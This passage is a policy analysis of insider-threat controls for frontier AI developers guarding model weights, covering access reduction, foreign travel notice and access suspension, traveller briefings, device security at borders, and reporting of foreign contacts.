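### What developers have committed to

The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* is the closest thing to an agreed industry baseline. The Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, based the brief on its members' publications and discussions with their security experts. On insider threats, the brief recommends giving each person only the access their job needs and requiring at least two administrators for critical tasks. It also recommends keeping records of permissions up to date, monitoring user behaviour, labelling sensitive data and training staff to notice insider threats. The Forum presents these as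 starting points that may not suit every firm.

The European Union has gone further into detail. Its voluntary code for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Safety and Security chapter applies to the few that make the most advanced models. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), several measures bear directly on who belongs on the list:

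- Companies run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or "might reasonably obtain", the ability to read or change unreleased weights, and on those with similar access to the systems that control them.
- They authorise each person and program that can reach the weights through a software interface, and review those authorisations at least every six months.
- They limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface without extra protections.
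- They keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically test the integrity of personnel.

The words "might reasonably obtain" cover an administrator who could grant herself access, whom a list of current permissions would miss. They less clearly cover someone who can silence an alarm but has no say over access, so a company should add that person on its own initiative.

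The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition of the full text. The duties also end once a company publishes or securely deletes the weights. Both limits are sensible for a reporting programme too. For example, an engineer who can copy only an obsolete model that anyone could download does not need to report her personal travel because of that access.

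Four of the five best-known US developers have signed up to these security measures. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, as signatories of the Code, and xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter only. It does not list Meta.

Neither the Forum's brief nor the Code's security measures mention foreign travel or foreign contacts. A developer could follow both in full without having a rule on either, so a signature is not evidence of one. Any of the five may have such rules internally. They would have reason to keep the details private, because a published list of the jobs covered would help an adversary find the people with access.

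Press reports describe some company practices, but they are not commitments. Mint's account of OpenAI's playground scenario suggests that the company teaches staff to recognise elicitation. It does not establish that an employee who meets a stranger like the one in the scenario must report the conversation.

### Fewer people with access, then more reports

A company could extend its reporting list to all staff. A universal rule is simple, treats everyone alike, and avoids revealing which employees have sensitive access, but the volume of reports is a problem.

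Suppose that each person under the full rules takes three trips abroad and reports two foreign contacts a year, and that the security team spends half an hour on each travel notice and an hour on each contact report. Suppose also that staff who must report only suspicious approaches each file one report every two years, which takes an hour to check. A real company should replace these assumptions with its own figures after a few months.

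| Who reports | Travel notices a year | Contact reports a year | Hours of work a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 covered staff, full rules | 600 | 400 | 700 |
| The same 200, plus 300 at SenL-3 who report only suspicious approaches | 600 | 550 | 850 |
| All 2,000 employees, full rules | 6,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |

If an analyst works 1,600 hours a year, the first arrangement takes less than half of one analyst's time and the last requires more than four analysts. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford four analysts, so the larger problem is that their attention suffers.

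Suppose foreign services make six real approaches in a year: four to the 200 covered staff, one to the 300 at SenL-3 and one to the remaining 1,500. Even if staff report every approach, analysts must find four real cases among 1,000 reports under the first arrangement, five among 1,150 under the second, and six among 10,000 if the full rules cover everyone. Compared with the second arrangement, covering everyone adds one real case and 6,150 hours of reading, mostly about holidays. Analysts who find nothing in hundreds of reports in a row will presumably start to skim, and may miss one of the other five cases.

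The sixth approach still matters, because an outsider can get into a building by befriending a receptionist. The company can give all 2,000 employees basic training and a phone number for reporting anything odd, without asking them to log their trips.

Before a company requires more staff to report, it should see how many people it can exempt by removing their access to the weights. A travel notice warns the company that someone who could take the weights may be in danger. If that person no longer has access, the same danger can't expose the weights, whether or not anyone files a report. Removing access also works against an employee who has already decided to lie, which a reporting rule does not.

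Suppose the illustrative company had 290 people with weight access before its first review. Twenty had changed teams and kept permissions they no longer used. Fifteen held standing access in case of an emergency, and the company assigned emergency work to an on-call rota of existing custodians instead. Another 55 were researchers who needed the model's outputs but didn't need to run their own code in the same environment as the weights, so the company moved them to a restricted interface. That left the present 200. On the same assumptions as before, the company avoids 450 reports and 315 hours of checking a year. More usefully, a foreign intelligence service has 90 fewer people through whom it could reach the weights.

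Cuts like these have drawbacks, and RAND's interviewees disagreed about how far to take them. Researchers who lose direct access may work more slowly. The restricted interface needs careful review, and the people who write it now belong on the list too. A very small group of custodians also has to cover nights, holidays and illness, and each member becomes a more attractive target. If only three people can approve a transfer and two must do so together, one resignation leaves nobody to cover an absence.

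A company should first remove access that staff don't use. It can find unused permissions in its access logs and withdraw them within weeks, whereas a safe interface for researchers may take months to build. Researchers waiting for the interface can still reach the weights, so the full reporting rules should apply to them until they switch to it.

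## Handling a trip abroad, from notice to return

Most covered staff will first deal with the reporting rules when they book a holiday. According to ODNI, government staff should report their trips so that their agency can warn them about threats at the destination and help if something goes wrong. Notice also lets an AI company switch off the traveller's access to the weights before they leave.

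A full procedure covers notice, risk rating, a decision on the trip, conditions, contact during the trip, changes of plan and an interview on return. US rules for cleared staff deal with most of these in detail, though for contractors the decision is a formality.

### Giving notice

SEAD 3 (Director of National Intelligence, 2017) requires cleared staff to submit an itinerary for any private trip abroad and get approval before they leave. Trips to Puerto Rico, Guam and other US territories don't count as travel abroad. The directive sets no minimum notice, but Sandia National Laboratories requires its cleared staff to report personal trips to any country at least 30 calendar days before they travel.

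Thirty days' notice is enough time to arrange a briefing and find someone to take over the traveller's duties. But people also book trips at short notice, and staff will soon ignore a deadline they often can't meet. A company could ask for 30 days' notice for higher-risk countries and five working days for the rest.

Family emergencies need a separate rule. SEAD 3 requires someone leaving in an emergency to tell their management, and preferably a security officer, before departure, and to file the full report within five business days of return. Sandia wants the report immediately on return. A company can handle emergency notice with a phone line staffed day and night. The caller gives a destination, a likely return date and a contact number, and the duty officer suspends their access before they leave. The officer should also ask how the news arrived, because a false message about a sick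 parent would be a good way to lure an engineer abroad.

For ordinary trips, contractors' security officers can use DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid*, a short checklist. The checklist doesn't explain its fields, so the purposes in this table are inferences.

| Field | When | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Name, countries, dates | Before | Fixes when to suspend and restore access |
| Full itinerary, with transport and carriers | Before | Reveals stopovers and border crossings; helps to locate a traveller who fails to arrive |
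| Passport data | Before | Identifies the traveller to a consulate; reveals whether a dual national will enter as a local citizen, which can limit consular help |
| Foreign companions and their relationship to the traveller | Before | Identifies people who could influence the traveller or come under pressure themselves |
| Planned contacts with foreign governments, companies or citizens, and the reasons | Before | Lets an analyst check the hosts, and gives a baseline for the return interview |
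| Emergency contact's name, address, phone number and relationship | Before | Gives the security team someone to call if the traveller goes silent |
| Contact with foreign intelligence; unusual or suspicious events | After | Prompts a counterintelligence debriefing |
| Departures from the itinerary | After | Corrects the record and may explain other events |
| Unplanned foreign contacts, and the reasons | After | Picks up approaches that began on the trip |
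| Legal or customs incidents | After | Reveals searches, fines or detentions that a state could use later |

A private firm can ask for less. For example, it needs to know which country's passport the traveller will use, but not the passport number, because it has few records to match the number with.

### Rating the risk

After logging the trip with the government, the security officer follows DCSA's checklist and looks up the destination in two sources. If it appears in the Worldwide Threat Assessment, the intelligence community's public report on threats to the United States, the officer arranges a briefing with a DCSA counterintelligence agent. If the State Department has issued a travel advisory for it, the officer passes the advisory on to the traveller. Every traveller also gets a link to a government guide called "Safe Travels".

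These lists are crude for this purpose. Mexico appears in the threat assessment, yet DCSA exempts travellers to Mexico from the briefing. The checklist also links to the 2018 edition of the assessment, so a contractor who follows the link will rate countries by an eight-year-old report. Travel advisories are mainly for ordinary visitors, and an AI engineer may still interest an intelligence service in a country where the risk of robbery is low. ODNI warns staff that foreign intelligence services often operate in friendly countries too.

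A company should rate the risk of the whole trip, including its purpose. It could treat a trip as higher-risk if the destination is on the company's own list of higher-risk places, or if a foreign government or an unfamiliar firm is paying. The company needs to make someone responsible for the list and set a date for its next review.

### Who approves a contractor's trip

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM); Amendment* (2021) describes the contractor's duty as reporting private foreign travel and obtaining "pre-approval" for it. That sounds as if an official decides on each trip. But under DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2021), number 2021-02, which came out a week before the amendment, the department considers a trip approved once these steps are complete:

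1. The employee tells the contractor's security officer about the trip.
2. The employee submits a full itinerary, and the contractor reports the trip to the government.
3. The contractor sends the employee the "Safe Travels" link, which the employee must review.
4. If the threat assessment lists the destination, the contractor coordinates with a DCSA counterintelligence agent about a briefing.

The process doesn't include a reply from the government, and an ordinary trip counts as approved even if DCSA never responds to the report. For a trip to a listed country, the contractor must contact the agent, but the letter has no instructions in case the agent doesn't answer. If a contractor uses DCSA's bulk upload, the trip may be over before the government learns of it. Government customers can add stricter approval rules in their contracts.

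Under SEAD 3, an agency can disapprove a private trip if the trip presents an unacceptable risk and the agency cannot reasonably ensure the safety of the traveller or of classified information. Someone who goes anyway may lose their clearance. ODNI also lets agencies keep a list of countries they approve in advance.

### Notification or approval

Requiring approval ensures that someone reviews each trip beforehand and can stop a dangerous one. An engineer who plans to visit a country that recently detained a colleague might welcome a refusal. However, a company that approves a trip appears to vouch for it, and a company that refuses one must justify its decision to an employee who may want to visit a dying relative. Staff who expect a refusal may not say where they are going. A private firm's right to control personal travel also depends on employment law.

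Notification seems the better rule for a company, provided that the company still decides whether the employee's access to the weights continues in the meantime. The employee can then decide whether to travel. Thiergart and colleagues also chose notification.

A company could require notice of travel to every country or only to those on a list. A list produces fewer notices, but it singles out staff who have family in the listed countries and misses approaches to staff in unlisted places such as London or Singapore. Requiring notice for every country lets the company treat everyone alike at the first step and reserve the briefing and interview for higher-risk trips.

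Staff should report both business and private trips. Contractors are exempt only for trips in direct support of a US government contract, so they must report a commercial sales trip just as they would a holiday. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020), which covers the department's own staff, requires advance approval for personal travel combined with an official trip. An AI company already knows about the flights it books, but it may not know that an employee is staying on for the weekend.

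Conferences deserve extra attention because organisers often publish speakers' names months ahead, which gives a foreign intelligence service time to prepare. A speaker can't list in advance everyone she will meet, but she can say who invited her, who is paying and what she will present. Sandia's rule on discussing sensitive subjects with nationals of sensitive countries covers chance meetings, so its staff may have more to report when they return.

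### A travel ban or suspended access

Banning travel to certain countries is the only measure in this procedure that protects employees from detention there. But it also separates employees from family in those countries for as long as they keep the job, and some would resign or lie. State travel bans differ because governments have powers that employers lack.

The company should suspend the traveller's access before departure, which removes much of what a foreign intelligence service could take from them. The suspension should cover every power that put the person on the covered list, which means closing open sessions, disabling the account and badge, revoking any code-signing keys, and taking the traveller off the rota for approving transfers or resetting passwords.

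Thiergart and colleagues call for suspending access when signs of risk emerge, not whenever someone travels. Their draft also confines all access to protected rooms, so a traveller from a company that complied fully could not log in from a hotel. Suspending the traveller's access would still stop anyone back home from using the account. If the company does this for every trip, including a weekend in Toronto, suspension no longer looks like an accusation.

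Even with her access suspended, the traveller still knows how the company trains its models, and a foreign intelligence service can tell her to wait until her access is restored. The company must also cover her work while she is away. If each of the illustrative company's 40 custodians takes two ten-day trips a year, they are away for a total of 800 days. That is an average of about two people at any time, though the number could easily reach ten in late December.

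Remote work is harder to handle because the employee is both abroad and on duty. An engineer who wants to spend August working from her sister's flat in Lisbon could do tasks that don't involve the weights, or use a nearby company office if it meets the same security standard. Her manager should settle this before she books, since a month without weight access may leave her with little to do.

Staff who live abroad cross borders too often for individual notices to be practical. DCSA requires contractor staff in this position to report all private travel outside their country of residence, but lets them combine trips in one report covering up to 120 days. The Department of Defense allows its own staff overseas to list unplanned day trips at least every 90 days, except trips to high-risk countries. Pilots and couriers whose jobs routinely take them abroad get similar treatment. A combined report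 arrives too late for anyone to suspend access, so a company that accepts one needs a standing safeguard, such as weight access that works only from inside the office.

### Contact and changes of plan

DCSA's checklist has no steps between departure and return. For higher-risk trips, a company should agree on a few check-ins with the traveller, perhaps on arrival, once a week and after landing at home. It should also decide in advance whom to call if the traveller misses one, starting with the traveller, then the emergency contact, then a lawyer or the consulate. Daily check-ins would be a nuisance, and staff would miss so many that nobody would take a missed one seriously.

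SEAD 3 discourages unplanned border crossings, however short, and requires travellers to report any change to the approved itinerary within five business days of return. Unplanned day trips to Canada or Mexico need no advance approval, but staff must report them by the same deadline. Sandia requires staff to report such crossings immediately on return.

A deadline of five business days after return is too late for a company that wants to help during the trip. An engineer who makes an unplanned border crossing on the second day of a two-week holiday could comply by reporting it nearly three weeks later. The deadline is adequate for a low-risk detour, such as from Belgium into Luxembourg. On higher-risk trips, the company should ask staff to report a crossing beforehand if possible and on the same day if not.

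### The return interview

Contractors arrange a debriefing with a DCSA agent only if the traveller reports contact with foreign intelligence or something unusual, so after most trips the government asks no questions. This saves a great deal of work, but it relies on travellers to recognise what is unusual, and elicitation is easy to miss.

A company can give every returning traveller a one-minute form and interview those back from higher-risk trips. The interviewer should ask everyone the same questions about particular events: whether anyone brought up the traveller's work, whether a device was ever out of her sight, what officials asked at the border, and whether anyone offered a job, a favour or a reason to stay in touch. The interview should happen within two or three working days of return, while memories are fresh, and before the company restores access. The company then handles any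 new friendship through its separate process for foreign contacts.

### How much work the trips create

Suppose the illustrative company's covered staff each take two trips a year, instead of the three assumed in earlier examples, and 40 of all their trips are higher-risk. The half-hour for each notice includes suspending and restoring access.

200 staff × 2 trips = 400 notices  
400 notices × 0.5 hours = 200 hours  
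40 higher-risk trips × 3 extra hours = 120 hours  
Total = 320 hours a year

The 320 hours are a fifth of one analyst's working year. At three trips each, with the same share of higher-risk travel, the total rises to 480 hours. Requiring notice only for higher-risk trips would cut the 320 hours to 140, so the all-country rule adds 180 hours a year, which is a small amount of work for a company with weights worth stealing. Travellers spend another 100 hours in total filling in the forms, at 15 minutes a form.

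### One visit home

Mira, a hypothetical engineer, is one of 40 custodians at the company. Her parents live in a country on the company's higher-risk list, and she wants to spend two weeks with them in June.

Mira files her notice on 1 May, 35 days before she flies. It lists a one-night stopover, her husband (a citizen of the destination country), and visits to her parents and to a cousin at a state university. Her sister in Sacramento is the emergency contact. An analyst rates the trip higher-risk because of the destination and calls Mira to ask what the cousin knows about her job. He knows that she works with computers.

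The company will suspend Mira's access, as it would for any trip, and restore it only after an interview. It doesn't decide whether she goes. A colleague takes her place on the approval rota. Mira has a briefing, collects a loan phone, and sees her login fail on the evening of 4 June. She carries no letter about the suspension, because a border officer who read it would learn that she normally has access.

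Mira leaves on 5 June and checks in on arrival. A week later she writes that the family wants to spend two days by the sea in a neighbouring country. The analyst looks up the country, sees no need for new conditions and updates the itinerary. On the way home on 19 June, a border officer asks where she works and takes the phone away for 20 minutes. She mentions this in her landing message and leaves the phone switched off.

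The interview takes place on 21 June. The officer may only have been curious, but the phone goes to the security team and never connects to a company system. Mira also recalls that her cousin asked whether her employer hires people abroad, so the analyst opens a contact report. On 23 June the company issues new credentials and restores her access. Not counting the half-hour for the notice, the analyst has spent three hours on the trip: 45 minutes on the rating and phone call, 45 on the briefing, 40 on the handover and messages, and 50 on the interview.

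### How the procedure fails

The most common failure is late notice. DCSA tells contractor staff who didn't report a trip beforehand to report it as soon as possible afterwards, and ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, also advises readers to report a trip they forgot. A company should welcome these reports, because an employee who expects punishment will keep quiet next time. But they come too late for the company to suspend the employee's access during the trip. Systems that hold weights should therefore refuse connections from abroad by default, so that an employee who forgets to report a trip still can't connect while away.

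Staff who are about to leave the company may never return for an interview after a trip. DCSA requires contractors to immediately report any foreign travel by departing employees. An AI company can ask about travel plans in the exit interview, after it has removed the person's access.

An employee can report a week in Paris and spend two days of it elsewhere, and the company has no border records to check. If the company suspends weight access for every trip, lying about the destination doesn't preserve access. The company loses only the chance to warn the traveller and ask the right questions afterwards. An employee could also conceal the whole trip by claiming to be at home. The company could address this by suspending access during any absence longer than three working days, wherever the person spends it. This would inconvenience people who stay at home, but it doesn't depend on honest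 reporting.

Routine approval is harder to notice because the records look perfect. Under the four steps for contractors, a security officer can approve an ordinary trip without considering whether it is wise. At the illustrative company, software could accept most of the 360 notices for ordinary trips, leaving the analyst time to read the rest. The head of security could also slip in ten invented notices a year, each with an obvious problem such as a nonexistent host, and count how many the analyst questions.

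The travel records are themselves worth stealing, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which employees can reach the weights, when each will be abroad, where their parents live and whom they plan to meet. Only the few people who handle trips should be able to open the records, so a company mailbox that dozens of people can search is a poor place to keep them. The system should log each time someone opens them. A few months after the return interview, the company can delete passport details and relatives' names and keep only the country and month, which is enough to notice repeated visits. Sandia recommends that staff keep their own record of personal travel, so anyone who later applies for a clearance needn't depend on their employer's copy.

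## Briefing travellers and securing their devices

A briefing prepares the traveller for the people she may meet, and device rules limit what those people can take from her. According to ODNI, cleared staff should have a briefing before any foreign trip, official or private. An AI company should also brief its covered staff but rely mainly on device rules to protect the weights, because some of those rules work even if the traveller forgets the briefing.

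### What to tell the traveller

ODNI warns staff about four kinds of targeting: a direct pitch, a new acquaintance at a professional conference who shares the traveller's interests, physical or electronic surveillance, and questioning at an airport or other point of entry. A useful briefing describes how each might happen to this traveller on this trip.

At a conference, a stranger might praise a researcher's paper, ask a fair question about it, and then ask what hardware her team uses. The University of Aberdeen's *Security When Working Overseas* advises staff to keep their talks and conversations abroad to what is already public. The researcher can prepare by rereading what her company has published on the subject. If a question goes further, she can say that she only discusses published work and ask about the other person's research.

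Travellers should keep their devices with them rather than leave them in the room safe, which hotel staff can usually open. They should also be wary of a new friend who keeps turning up or wants to move the conversation somewhere private.

At a border, a traveller should answer questions truthfully and briefly. She can name her employer and describe her job in general terms. A lie may be an offence, and it gives the officer leverage over her. If the questions turn to technical details, she can say that the information is confidential and ask to call the company or her consulate. She may not have a right to stay silent, so the briefing should cover the law at her destination and at any stopover. The company should tell her plainly that it doesn't expect her to risk prison to protect a laptop.

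A traveller needs the phone numbers of the company's duty officer, the consulate and a local lawyer on paper, because the authorities may take her phone. The company should also give her the questions for her return interview before she leaves, because she is more likely to notice that a laptop has moved, or that two strangers asked her the same thing, if she knows that someone will ask about it.

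### Briefings without current intelligence

A general briefing covers habits that help anywhere, while one based on current intelligence can warn travellers about a particular conference, hotel or front company. Contractors get the intelligence-based kind from a DCSA agent before trips to listed countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Foreign Travel Briefing Program* requires staff who hold or are eligible for access to classified information to have a briefing before they visit China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and lets them ask for one before other trips.

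A private firm may have no intelligence to give its travellers, but it can partly make up for this with reports from staff who have returned from trips. If two engineers met the same persistent "investor" in Singapore, the firm should tell the next engineer about him before she flies there.

Public warnings also help if someone reads them promptly. Hong Kong changed its rules on compelled decryption on 23 March 2026, and the US consulate issued an alert three days later. Schneier (2026) relayed the alert on 7 April in *Hong Kong Police Can Force You to Reveal Your Encryption Keys*. A company that updated its briefing slides once a year could have sent staff through Hong Kong with the wrong advice for months. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Device security for travel and telework abroad* recommends assessing each trip separately and does not list risks by country.

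### How devices are compromised on the road

Border inspections and hotel-room intrusions can expose the data on a device. An intruder who has a whole evening with the device may also install software that keeps running after the traveller goes home.

Whoever runs a hostile Wi-Fi network can see which services a device contacts and may be able to direct its user to a fake login page. Encryption hides most of the content, but it doesn't protect a password typed into that page. Free USB drives and public charging stations can also carry malicious software.

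The University of Cincinnati's *Travel & Cybersecurity* advises travellers to avoid unknown drives and charging stations, to assume that someone is monitoring everything they do online, and to treat any device taken out of their sight as compromised. By that standard, Mira's loan phone counted as compromised after the border officer took it away for 20 minutes, even if he only looked at the lock screen.

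### Searches at the US border

Covered staff in the United States can have their devices searched even if they are not visiting a high-risk country, because American officers may search devices when travellers leave or enter the country. The current rules are in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's directive *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), which took effect on 1 January and covers phones, laptops, smartwatches, SIM cards and flash drives.

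Officers can search a device in two ways. In a basic search, an officer looks through the device without copying it, and needs no suspicion. In an advanced search, the officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents. An advanced search requires a senior supervisor's approval, and either reasonable suspicion of a violation of a law the agency enforces or a national security concern. Using equipment only to get past a password doesn't make a search advanced.

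Officers may examine only what is on the device, and must not deliberately use it to reach data stored solely elsewhere. Before they start, they disconnect it from networks or ask the traveller to do so. They may still examine emails and documents that an app has saved for offline reading, because these are on the device.

Under the directive, travellers must present their devices in a condition that allows inspection, and officers may ask for passcodes. If officers can't get into a device, the agency can keep it, ordinarily for up to five days, though managers can extend this repeatedly. The other consequences depend on the traveller's status. According to Caltech's *Inspection of People and Baggage*, officers can't detain a US citizen indefinitely for withholding a password, but they may turn a foreign visitor away and may question a green card holder's right to live in the country. A company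 with many foreign staff should therefore match its advice to each traveller's status.

Officers must treat business information as confidential, but the agency may share copies that it lawfully retains with other law enforcement agencies, including foreign ones. The directive gives travellers no enforceable rights, and the courts have given them little additional protection. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, the majority of a federal appeals court held in *US v. Alisigwe* that phone searches at the border are routine and need no individual suspicion. One judge agreed with the outcome but rejected that conclusion.

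US border searches of electronic devices are rising but remain rare. Oliver (2026), in *U.S. border agents searching electronic devices is way up*, reports 55,318 searches in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 47,047 the year before and 41,767 the year before that. Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices* puts the number of travellers that year at more than 419 million, which is about one search for every 7,600. Most searches are basic, with 13,824 basic and 1,075 advanced searches between April and June 2025, according to Unpublished's *More electronic devices being searched at the U.S. border than ever before* (2025).

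If the illustrative company's staff make 400 trips a year and officers search them on return at the average rate, the company should expect about one search every 19 years. The true search rate could be much higher. The average includes people who drive across the border every day, and CP24's *Electronic device searches by U.S. border officials are on the rise* (2025) reports that about 78 per cent of those searched in the previous fiscal year were not US citizens.

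### Compelled passwords in Hong Kong and Britain

Hong Kong's police have wider powers in national security cases. Under the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026), they can require a password from a suspect and from anyone who owns, controls or has used the device, is authorised to access it, or knows how to unlock it. Refusing without a reasonable excuse carries up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000 (about $12,700). Giving false information carries up to three years in prison, so the briefing should warn travellers never to give a wrong password or pretend to have forgotten the right one.

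The Hong Kong government's *HKSAR Government strongly disapproves of misleading information and biased smear* (2026) says that police can't stop people at random to demand passwords and normally need a magistrate's warrant first. However, the rules allow a search without a warrant when getting one isn't reasonably practicable. Schneier warns that the rules apply even to someone who is only changing planes. Muller (2026) reports in *Hong Kong* that a confidentiality agreement with an employer is no defence, since the obligation to give up a password overrides any duty of confidentiality.

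The rules also cover material that officers can reach through the device. An American officer following the directive will not open a cloud account, but Hong Kong police may do so if they reasonably believe it holds relevant evidence. An empty laptop therefore gives little protection in Hong Kong if its browser is still signed in to the company's systems.

British officers can demand passwords too. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Schedule 7* explains that specially accredited officers at UK ports can question and search people without suspicion to determine whether they are involved in terrorism. Wilfully refusing to answer questions or hand over passwords and PINs is an offence. Officers can keep a device for seven days to examine it, or longer if they may need it as evidence. The UK government's *Schedule 3* code of practice describes a separate power to stop people to determine whether they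 have engaged in hostile activity, which includes espionage.

### Four measures, in order

The cheapest measure is to leave work devices at home. Commerce Department staff may not take government equipment on personal trips, whatever the destination. For official trips, their bureau's IT office must either clear the equipment to leave the country or issue travel devices. An AI company could adopt the same rule, and it would then not need to issue travel devices for most holidays.

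Travellers should also leave behind their authentication keys, the small devices or phone apps that prove who is logging in. They should leave any written recovery codes too, since a code can often replace a lost key. An impostor may also call the help desk and claim to be a traveller who has lost her phone. The help desk should therefore have a list of covered staff who are away, and should refuse to reset their accounts for weight systems until they return in person.

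If the traveller needs a computer, the company can lend her a clean one holding only the files she needs for the trip, such as her slides. She should use a temporary email account that has no access to her normal mailbox. These steps limit what a search or an intrusion can expose, though they prevent neither. The pool of devices can be small. If the illustrative company issues a laptop and phone for each of its 40 higher-risk trips, and each set is unavailable for 15 days including checks, fewer than two sets are unavailable on average. Eight sets would probably cover the December peak.

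Third, the company blocks weight access on its own servers. Besides suspending the traveller's account, it can refuse connections from internet addresses registered abroad. An attacker can get around the location block by routing the connection through a rented machine in California, so it can't replace suspension. Weight systems should also refuse any computer the company hasn't registered. Before relying on these settings, the security team should try to log in from abroad with a test account.

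Finally, staff should hand in the device on return, before it connects to anything at work. A technician can inspect it if something suspicious happened, and otherwise wipe it and put it back in the pool. Wiping removes ordinary malicious software but can miss tampering with the hardware or with the low-level code that starts the machine. Retiring the device is safest, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Travelling Overseas With Electronic Devices* (2021) cautions organisations not to do so lightly because of the expense. At an assumed $1,500 a set, retiring one set after each of the 40 higher-risk trips would cost $60,000 a year. An AI company can afford that, but it would save much of the money by retiring a device only when it has been out of the traveller's sight.

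| Measure | What it stops | If the traveller makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Leave work devices and keys at home | Theft of work files and stored credentials at a border or hotel | Fails if she packs the laptop anyway |
| Loan device with minimal data | Large losses from a search, a hotel intrusion or a malicious accessory | Partly works; exposes any account she signs in to |
| Suspended account | Use of her credentials to reach the weights from any location | Still works |
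| Block on foreign connections | Direct logins from abroad, including on unreported trips | Still works, unless the attacker routes through an address at home |
| Isolation and wiping on return | Most malicious software that would spread to office systems | Fails if she connects first, unless the network refuses the device |

Suppose Mira types her password into a fake hotel login page, plugs in a free USB drive and forgets to report either. The attacker now has her password and controls a loan laptop with a few slides on it, but her account is suspended and the weights remain out of reach. The measures in the table would not help if she also told a friendly stranger how the company trains its models.

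### The phone the company doesn't own

A traveller can follow all the rules for work devices and still carry a personal phone with work messages, an authentication app and the names of everyone on her team. A smartwatch may display the same messages.

The company can avoid most of this problem by giving covered staff a separate work phone and keeping work accounts off their personal phones. Staff who already use personal phones for work should remove their work accounts a few days before departure. The company can also end the sessions from its own servers. Travellers should never delete things in the queue at the border, because an officer may think they are destroying evidence.

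For higher-risk trips, the company can offer a loan phone. Some travellers will refuse it because their own phone holds their bank card, their boarding pass and the app they use to talk to their parents. Others will carry both and use the personal one for everything. An officer may also wonder why someone's phone has no photographs on it. The offer is still worth making, but the company should plan for travellers to bring their personal phones too.

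If an officer or anyone else takes a traveller's personal phone out of her sight, she shouldn't use it for work accounts again until she has reset or replaced it. The company should pay for the replacement, so that she doesn't have to buy a new phone because she reported a search.

### Testing whether a briefing works

The Commerce Department states that a briefing makes its staff and information less vulnerable to foreign collection, but its programme page has no measurements to support this. Attendance records wouldn't show whether briefings work, because a traveller can attend one and still answer a stranger's questions.

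A company can run its own trial by randomly assigning travellers to a leaflet or a live briefing. Then, before they leave, it could send each of them a message from an invented conference organiser who asks for slightly more detail about their work than an organiser would need, and compare the share in each group who report it. Staff should know that such tests happen, and failing one should lead to a conversation, not discipline.

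A trial limited to the 40 higher-risk trips would probably be too small. Suppose that half of those who get the leaflet report the message, against 70 per cent of those who get the live briefing. With 20 trips in each group, that means 10 reports against 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. With all 400 trips, it means 100 against 140, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 400 trips involve only 200 people, though, so the company should keep each person in the same group all year and vary the message. Even a clear result would show only that the briefing helps people spot a suspicious message at their desks, which is easier than recognising a suspicious approach from a friendly stranger at a conference dinner.

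## Reporting foreign contacts

If a stranger's questions go too far, an employee should tell the security team the same day, wherever the stranger comes from, because he may be working for an intelligence service. She should also tell the company about a friend abroad whom she calls every week, but only once unless something important changes, because the friend is almost certainly harmless.

Some rules treat suspicious approaches and lasting relationships alike. The Victorian Government's *Protocol for reporting suspicious contacts*, for officials in the Australian state, requires a report on any contact that seems suspicious, unusual or persistent, or that "becomes ongoing". Officials can therefore have to use the same form to report a friendship from a language class and an attempt at blackmail. James Cook University's *Foreign Contact Concern Report* has almost the same threshold for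 university staff. Sandia National Laboratories lists lasting relationships separately from requests that might be elicitation. An AI company should separate them too, because all its employees can report suspicious approaches, while only covered staff need to declare relationships.

### Reporting a suspicious approach

Whether staff report a contact should not depend on the person's nationality, since a foreign intelligence service can send an American. The State Department's *Security Awareness and Contact Reporting* (2001) required staff to report people "of any nationality" who sought unauthorised access to sensitive information.

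Employees need examples more than definitions. The Victorian list of warning signs includes a strong interest in one aspect of someone's work, an introduction to a second person with the same interest, and inappropriate gifts or hospitality. An AI company could add payment for vaguely described work, a request to move to a private messaging app, and any hint of harm to relatives abroad.

The report can be short. The details SEAD 3 requires include the date, the people involved, how they made contact, any electronic address and what they wanted to know. The Victorian form adds who started the conversation and whether the employee and the contact agreed to meet again. An email address is especially useful because the security team can search for it in colleagues' mail. The employee should keep the messages, stop replying and leave the investigation to the security team. She should report the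 contact even if she gave nothing away.

SEAD 3 requires reporting a contact "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline in days. Ashley Jones, who edits a blog for job seekers with security clearances, notes that many websites wrongly apply the five-day travel deadline to contacts (*The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*). A company could ask staff to report suspicious approaches the same day and new relationships within two weeks.

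### Four ways to define a reportable relationship

SEAD 3, issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, requires the people it covers to report any continuing association with a known foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact", and any contact with a foreign national that involves "the exchange of personal information". It exempts limited or casual public contact.

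A single lunch with a friend's foreign business partners doesn't count as "continuing", according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees*. "Known" means staff don't have to ask everyone they meet at a conference what their citizenship is. But the directive doesn't define "personal information", which ClearanceJobs (2019) describes as a new test in clearance reporting. Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer, asks in ClearanceJobs whether the term includes photographs on a private social media account or a business card with a direct phone number.

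For contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter 2021-02* (2021) narrows the second test to cases that meet three conditions:

1. The employee knows the foreign national's name and nationality.
2. The employee gave information that the public could not reasonably be expected to find and that she would not willingly make public.
3. The contact recurs, or the employee expects it to.

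Jones gives the example of an engineer who works every week with someone from a partner country. Giving her opinion on a subsystem doesn't meet the second condition, but giving her home address or the name of her children's school does. Jones adds that the State Department doesn't require a report when an employee and a foreign contact have only exchanged personal information. A contractor can therefore have to report a friendship that a diplomat would not.

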